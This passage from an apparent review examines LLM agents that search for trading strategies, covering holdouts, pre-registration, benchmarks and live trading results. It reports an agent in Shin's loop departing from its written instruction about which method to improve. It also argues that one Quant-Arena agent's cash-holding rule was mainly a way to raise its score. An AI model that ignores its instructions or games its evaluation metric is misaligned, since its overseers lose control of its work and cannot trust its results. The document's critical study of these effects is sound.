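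When an audit's results shape the next search, the search can start optimising to pass the audit. For example, the audit rejected a strong candidate because its positions had a correlation of 0.726 with those of an accepted one, above the limit of 0.7. A later cycle could pass with a variant at 0.69 that adds hardly anything new. This can happen even if the search has no access to the limit, because repeated selection will favour whatever passes.

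The audit also leaks information about the development data. It has six possible verdicts, so even one verdict in each of 11 cycles allows about 363 million different sequences of verdicts. With that many, the worst-case bound from Dwork and colleagues offers no protection. The actual damage is probably much smaller, because 11 audits guide the search far less closely than thousands of individual scores. An audit that can only stop a search would leak less than one that explains what to change. In either case, the final test data must stay outside both loops, as they do in EvoQuantLab.

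### Pre-registration for a research loop

Pre-registration means recording the hypothesis, data and analysis before seeing the results. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* recorded its strategies, selection rules and statistical corrections before it had any data or model outputs. Four days later, the researchers hashed the plan, settings and analysis code. A lock on the 2026 test prices checked this hash before opening, and a log recorded every read. Later changes went into a dated list of deviations.

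A single pre-registered hypothesis faces almost no deflation. Gençay points out that this rewards a researcher for starting with a specific idea instead of trying a thousand variants. For a language model, so little deflation may be too lenient, since other people's backtests have already filtered its ideas.

Researchers can pre-register an agent's search procedure without knowing which hypotheses it will try. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, fixed the evaluator, let the agent edit only one file and logged every attempt. The agent looked for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro-area economic growth. Three searches ran 661 experiments in total on data up to 2016. Shin assembled the 2017–2025 data only after the searches ended, so the agent had no holdout file to find. Each winner was then scored once on that data.

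| Search | Error compared with a simple average, search data | Error compared with a simple average, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% lower | 5% lower |
| 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

Two of the three methods still showed improvements on the holdout, but it had only 36 quarters and neither improvement was statistically significant. Shin also warns that the model may have memorised economic data from the holdout years.

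The log showed that written instructions did not confine the agent. Shin told the agent to improve one forecasting method without combining it with others, but also encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. The second search, which had the best results, switched to a method based on ranking the forecasters. The code could enforce only the limits that Shin had built into it, such as the fixed evaluator.

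Most published trading studies offer much less protection. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on language models in trading. Only 9% reported a result that accounted for multiple testing, and only five papers included all three of trading costs, a control for leaked information and a trial count. Zhang reports that only two of five pre-registered hypotheses about the papers' weaknesses passed.

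### What strict testing costs

A small vocabulary excludes true ideas along with false ones. Zhang's system can't test a hypothesis outside its vocabulary until someone extends the trusted code, and each extension can introduce a new leak. AQuA's formulas have the same limit. So a campaign that finds nothing may have missed a true idea that its vocabulary couldn't express.

Strict gates also reject real signals. Suppose that a strategy must pass a one-sided 5% test in discovery, validation and the holdout, and that each period is as long as its counterpart in Zhang's QQQ campaign. A worthless strategy has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all three. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 1% chance, and one with a true ratio of 3 would fail slightly more than half the time. Longer periods would help far more than additional gates.

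Zhang may have rejected a profitable strategy in campaigns on selling same-day SPY options. Zhang considers the profit real and mostly unrelated to market drift. The best variant met seven of eight conditions and missed the last by 0.0135% of the spread's width, in a discovery period that contained three market shocks. Zhang did not relax the condition. Keeping conditions fixed prevents researchers from making exceptions for favourite strategies.

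A single-use holdout also has to be replaced once it has been opened, and six months of new data take six months to collect, however quickly the agent works. Zhang marked the QQQ holdout as used for the rejected rule, but the holdout offers less protection if other candidates can be tested on the same months. A researcher who knows even one result has a reason to prefer some ideas over others. Zhang left the holdout unopened in the campaign on technical-analysis rules because every candidate had already lost money in validation.

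## How the gains hold up on unseen data and in live markets

A holdout has to be long as well as unseen. Because an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√*y* over *y* years, its *t*-statistic is roughly

*t* ≈ Sharpe ratio × √*y*.

Researchers usually want a *t*-statistic of at least 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, slightly better than the US stock market's 0.49, needs (2/0.6)², or about 11, years of data before its expected *t* reaches 2. Even then, its measured *t* has only a 50% chance of reaching 2, because half of all estimates fall below the true value.

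| True Sharpe ratio | Years until the expected *t* is 2 | Years for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A holdout therefore provides stronger evidence about a strategy with a high claimed Sharpe ratio than about one with a modest ratio. Suppose that one candidate in ten has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, the rest are worthless, and each must reach a *t* of 2 on a one-year holdout to pass. A good candidate passes 8% of the time and a worthless one 2%. Passing raises the probability that a candidate is good from 10% to 28%, but failing lowers it only to 9.5%. If the good candidates have a true Sharpe ratio of 3 instead, passing raises the probability to 80% and failing lowers it to 2%.

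A failed holdout can thus refute a spectacular backtest while leaving a modest edge possible, as happened with Gençay's best strategy.

### Five attempts and a sealed year

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback from backtests helps agents find strategies that work later. Each agent received daily prices and individual orders for 3,042 Chinese stocks and wrote a program that scored every stock each day. The evaluator bought the 75 highest-scoring stocks in equal amounts and deducted trading costs, including market impact. Each agent could test up to five programs on data from 2022 and 2023, then submitted one, which the evaluator ran once on data from 2024.

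The study covered nine models at every level of reasoning effort they offered, 38 configurations in all. Each configuration also made a single attempt without any feedback. These are the averages for each model's best configuration:

| | Single attempt | With feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, 2022–2023 | 41.8 | 52.2 | +10.4 |
| Score, 2024 | 34.2 | 39.8 | +5.7 |
| Annual return, 2024 | −3.4% | −0.6% | +2.9 points |

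A little over half of the score improvement carried over to the sealed year, but returns rose for only four of the nine models. Qian and colleagues conclude that part of what the agents learned applied only to 2022 and 2023.

This comparison is flawed because the "best" configuration is the one with the highest total score, and 70% of that score comes from 2024. Comparing all 38 configurations with their own single attempts avoids this selection effect. In that comparison, the average 2024 return was −4.0% with feedback and −12.3% without, and feedback helped in 26 of 38 cases. Nearly all of the gain came from OpenAI's three models, whose returns rose by an average of 19 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for the other six models.

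Much of the progress during the research period came from fixing poor first programs. Two runs whose first programs trailed the market by about 45 percentage points a year improved by more than 50 points, while the median run improved by 7.

One configuration beat the market in 2024, contrary to the abstract's claim that no model did. GPT-6 Sol at medium effort returned 18.4%, compared with 17.1% for an equal investment in each of the stocks. One narrow win among 38 configurations could easily be luck, and the strategy lost 36% at its worst point. Its research-period score was the lowest of Sol's five, so nobody relying on that score would have chosen it.

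Low exposure explains part of the shortfall. In 35 of the 38 configurations, the account held an average of between 34% and 48% of its capital in stocks, and idle cash earned nothing. If its stocks had matched the market, such an account would have earned at most about 8%.

A strategy called Kepler-1 ranks far above all the tested models on the public leaderboard, with a gain of 93% in 2024. It belongs to Einsia AI, the company behind the benchmark. Because the strategy is proprietary, outsiders can't check how many versions the company tried or whether its developers had already seen data from 2024.

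### The strategy that mostly held cash

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models. Its program bought stocks only when the median stock had risen over both the last 5 and the last 20 trading days, and otherwise held cash. It was out of the market on about three quarters of days in 2024 and returned 10.7%, with a maximum drawdown of 6.8%.

The rule's timing can reasonably be called prudent, because the rule uses only past prices and the agent fixed it before the test. It kept the account in cash while the market fell by almost 30% in January and early February. Holding cash also carried a penalty later in 2024, when prices recovered, because the score compared the account with the market. Astra found a similar rule in another run, at maximum effort.

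The timing of the rule is the first evidence that it was a product of the score. Astra's first three programs had no such rule, and the feedback showed losses of 12.2% in 2022 and 13.6% in 2023. Moving to cash was the easiest way to raise the score. The published formula gives excess return a weight of 60%, so if the market had been flat, replacing a 13% annual loss with cash would have added about 8 points out of 100 without any skill at choosing stocks.

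An account that never traded would also have scored reasonably well. The published formula gives it about 37 points for 2024 if all the measures of forecasting skill count as neutral. That is higher than the scores of 20 of the 38 configurations, although the exact formula for the sealed year is secret. Ranking the inactive account above most strategies may be justified, since 25 of the 38 made no money.

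One year is too short to settle the question. Buying the whole market on a random quarter of days would have earned about 4% on average in 2024. If the market's volatility was 30%, the results of random timing would vary by about 13 percentage points by chance, so Astra's 10.7% is unremarkable. Its advantage also came largely from avoiding one decline at the start of the year. The rule may be sensible, but the agent had a reason to adopt it whether or not it could predict anything. It would be more informative to test the rule on other years against random timing with the same number of days in the market.

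### A favourable result from the same market

In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) also had agents study Chinese stocks on data from 2022 and 2023, but got a much more positive result. Each of four models started from seven brokerage research reports and improved on their ideas over seven rounds. The 28 runs produced 3,897 candidate factors, about 139 per run.

A fixed rule was then used to choose factors from each run, based only on data from the research period. Factors needed a Sharpe ratio of at least 3, and any factor whose returns were too similar to those of one already chosen was excluded. The evaluator combined the chosen factors into one signal and tested it on data from 2024 and 2025. The evaluator measured how much the higher-ranked half of stocks outperformed the average, after removing returns explained by industry and by common styles such as company size and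 momentum.

In 19 of the 28 runs, the combined signal passed with a Sharpe ratio of at least 2. Over 485 trading days, a ratio of 2 corresponds to a *t*-statistic of 2.8, which a single worthless signal would reach about once in 400 attempts. Applying the same rule only to factors from the first round, before any feedback, gave 12 passes. Feedback therefore improved the signals' performance on unseen data as well as their scores in the research period.

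The research-period scores revealed nothing about which models had found lasting signals:

| Model | Average Sharpe ratio of chosen factors, research period | Sharpe ratio of combined signal, unseen data |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.86 | 4.48 |
| gpt-6.1-terra | 3.74 | 4.28 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 3.86 | 2.87 |
| muse-spark-1.3 | 3.68 | 2.30 |

The last column can exceed the middle one because combining different factors reduces noise. The last column also leaves out runs in which no factor qualified. The two GPT models proposed more varied ideas in each round, while the other two models increasingly adjusted earlier ideas. Across the 28 runs, those with more similar ideas tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.43). This is only an association, but repeatedly adjusting one idea is an effective way to fit noise.

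Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have read about 2024 and 2025 in training. The choice of reports also relied on earlier runs whose feedback included data from 2024, so it wasn't entirely independent of the test years. The biggest limitation is that the score ignores trading costs. Suppose a signal has a Sharpe ratio of 4 and a volatility of 3%, so it earns 12% a year. If the portfolio replaces a fifth of its stocks every day, and each sale and purchase together cost 0.2% of the amount replaced, trading costs come to about 10% a year and leave a return of about 2%.

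The two benchmarks' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. In Quant-Arena, 31 of the 38 configurations had a positive average rank correlation between stock scores and next-period returns in 2024, meaning that they ranked stocks better than chance would. But across the configurations, this correlation was almost unrelated to profit. The portfolio bought only the top 2.5% of stocks, and for six of the nine models, the stocks with the highest scores did worse than those ranked somewhat lower. A signal that works across half the market can therefore fail in the few stocks a portfolio buys. In *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, an article for investment professionals, Küçükoğlu (2026) likewise distinguishes a detectable pattern from an investable one.

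### Published agents over longer periods

Many published trading agents choose each trade themselves instead of writing a rule. Their developers have often tested them on a few famous stocks over a few months. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) retested two of these agents, FinMem and FinAgent, in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*

FinMem's developers reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for trading Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. When Li and colleagues repeated the test with two OpenAI models, they got 0.93 and 0.40. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over six months is about 1.4, so even the original figure was less than two standard errors above zero. The earlier studies left out details such as trading costs, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

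The main test with the FINSABER framework covered 2004 to 2024 and drew new stocks for each period from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, which avoids survivorship bias. On randomly chosen stocks, buying and holding had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The language models' training data probably covered most of these years, which should have helped the two agents.

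Neither agent had a statistically significant alpha, but the test couldn't rule out a useful one. On stocks with strong recent gains, FinAgent's estimated alpha was 6.6% a year with a *p*-value of 0.35, which implies a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Its average return on those stocks was 14.0% a year, the highest of any strategy tested, though its Sharpe ratio was lower than buy-and-hold's.

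Li and colleagues also conclude that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The evidence for the claim about falling markets is weaker, because they count a year as a bear market only if the S&P 500 fell by at least 20%, and 2008 was probably the only such year in their sample.

A newer test found the opposite in a falling market. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models manage portfolios of large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. All six lost less than the market in 2022, mainly because they held a lot of cash. In 2020, holding cash hurt their returns. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Astra's success with a cash rule could therefore depend heavily on the year.

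None of Wang's 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so confirming a true alpha of 5% would take about eight years. The average alpha across all runs is more informative. It was −2.3%, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. That interval may be too narrow because it treats the results of different models trading on the same days as independent.

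Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector. Decisions made without skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these substitutes on average, and the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th. Two runs that differed only in their random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so ranking models by one run each is mostly guesswork. A simple trend-following rule earned more than every agent in 2020 and 2026.

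### Live markets

Live tests rule out leaked future data, but so far they have been short. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 trading days in 2025. All 21 gained between 1.8% and 6.3% on US stocks. On Polymarket, where people bet on future events, 17 lost money, and success in one market was almost unrelated to success in the other.

The stock results don't show that the models had skill, because the comparison includes no passive benchmark. The models' annualised Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.6 to 2.6, a spread smaller than the standard error of about 2.2 for a ratio measured over 50 days. Yu and colleagues argue that the agents weren't guessing, because delaying their decisions generally lowered returns. The drop was clearest on Polymarket, at around 2%, but for stocks a two-day delay slightly improved the average return.

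In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran agents for two months on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ether. The best agent on Tesla had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, compared with 6.00 for holding the stock. Each ratio has a standard error of about 2.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The agent also earned less than holding the stock, 40.8% compared with 46.9%. Both live benchmarks simulate the trades, and the return formulas in their papers don't deduct trading costs.

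The largest record comes from a company that operates trading agents for its users. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two fleets of these agents. In the first, 3,505 agents traded highly speculative cryptocurrencies with users' money for 21 days. Only 16% made a profit, and the median account lost about half its value. Each trade cost 2.3%, so trading costs alone would have halved an account that was traded in full 30 times.

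The second fleet traded perpetual futures from June to August 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. By late July it had lost $217,000, or $148,000 before fees. Over four days in August, its agents made money on 41% of completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. That period is very short, and the agents bet on rising prices more often than the traders did. The traders also came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may favour successful ones. However, the simulation ignored slippage and funding payments, so real results could have been worse.

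Better exits would have helped this fleet more than better forecasts. Barton and colleagues calculated that automatically closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have added 0.39% per position, mainly by preventing very large losses. None of the 16 exit rules they tried made the fleet profitable. They also found that small differences in timing could turn a gain into a loss. In one comparison, two agents were identical except that their schedules differed by 15 minutes, and one lost $88 while the other gained $21.

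These live records are only indirect evidence about research loops, because the agents made each trade themselves or followed users' instructions, and nobody had selected the agents from hundreds of backtests. None of the records covers a strategy that an automated search found and a fund then traded with real money.

### Why the results disagree

| System or study | Task and data | Candidates tried | Test | Result |
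|---|---|---|---|---|
| MadEvolve | Bitcoin forecasts and execution, by the minute | 743 in its largest run | 10 later months, same simulator | Much of the gain lasted |
| AQuA | Forecasts of 30-minute US stock returns | Not reported | 5 later years, assumed costs | Sharpe ratio of about 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Daily ranking of Chinese stocks | About 139 per run | 2 later years, no costs | 19 of 28 passed |
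| Qian and colleagues, Quant-Arena | Daily ranking and portfolio of Chinese stocks | At most 5 per run | 1 later year, with costs | 1 of 38 beat the market |
| Gençay's main search | Portfolios of US stocks, daily data | 102 | 4 later years, with costs | Rejected |
| Zhang's search for QQQ options | Same-day option trades | Thirteen runs | 6 later months, with costs | Rejected |
| Li and colleagues | Daily trades in single US stocks | Two published agents | 20 years, with costs | No significant alpha |
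| Wang | Weekly portfolio decisions, US stocks | No search | 3 separate years, with costs | No significant alpha |
| Barton and colleagues | Frequent cryptocurrency trades | No search | Live prices, partly real money | Lost money |

The favourable studies that report their number of trials tested more candidates than Quant-Arena did, so the number of trials doesn't explain the pattern. Extra trials do less damage when each score is precise and the selection rule keeps several different signals instead of only the top scorer.

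Data frequency probably matters more. A system that forecasts thousands of stocks every day, or one asset every minute, makes many separate bets, so even a small real advantage can produce a Sharpe ratio high enough to detect within a year or two. An agent that adjusts ten stocks once a week may need decades to prove a similar advantage per trade. Some of the negative results therefore come from tests that were very unlikely to detect a real advantage.

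Frequent trading also makes a result depend more on assumed costs and prices. Gains in execution, such as MadEvolve's, are especially sensitive to these assumptions because they depend on how the simulator fills orders. The benefit of better execution also seems limited by forecast quality, since Barton and colleagues' exit rules reduced losses but did not make up for poor forecasts.

The type of test explains much of the remaining disagreement. Favourable studies tend to measure the quality of a signal, ignore trading costs or assume low ones, or reuse the simulator from the search. Unfavourable studies more often test whether a complete portfolio makes money after costs or beats the market. Selective publication may widen the gap, since developers have more reason to publish a system that worked.

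Because both studies cover Chinese stocks, one could test this explanation directly by running the factors from Report2Alpha-Bench through Quant-Arena's evaluator for 2024, with its costs and its limit of 75 stocks. If the factors still beat the market, differences in the research process, such as starting from professional reports and trying many more ideas, would matter most. If they don't, trading costs and portfolio construction would be the likelier explanation.
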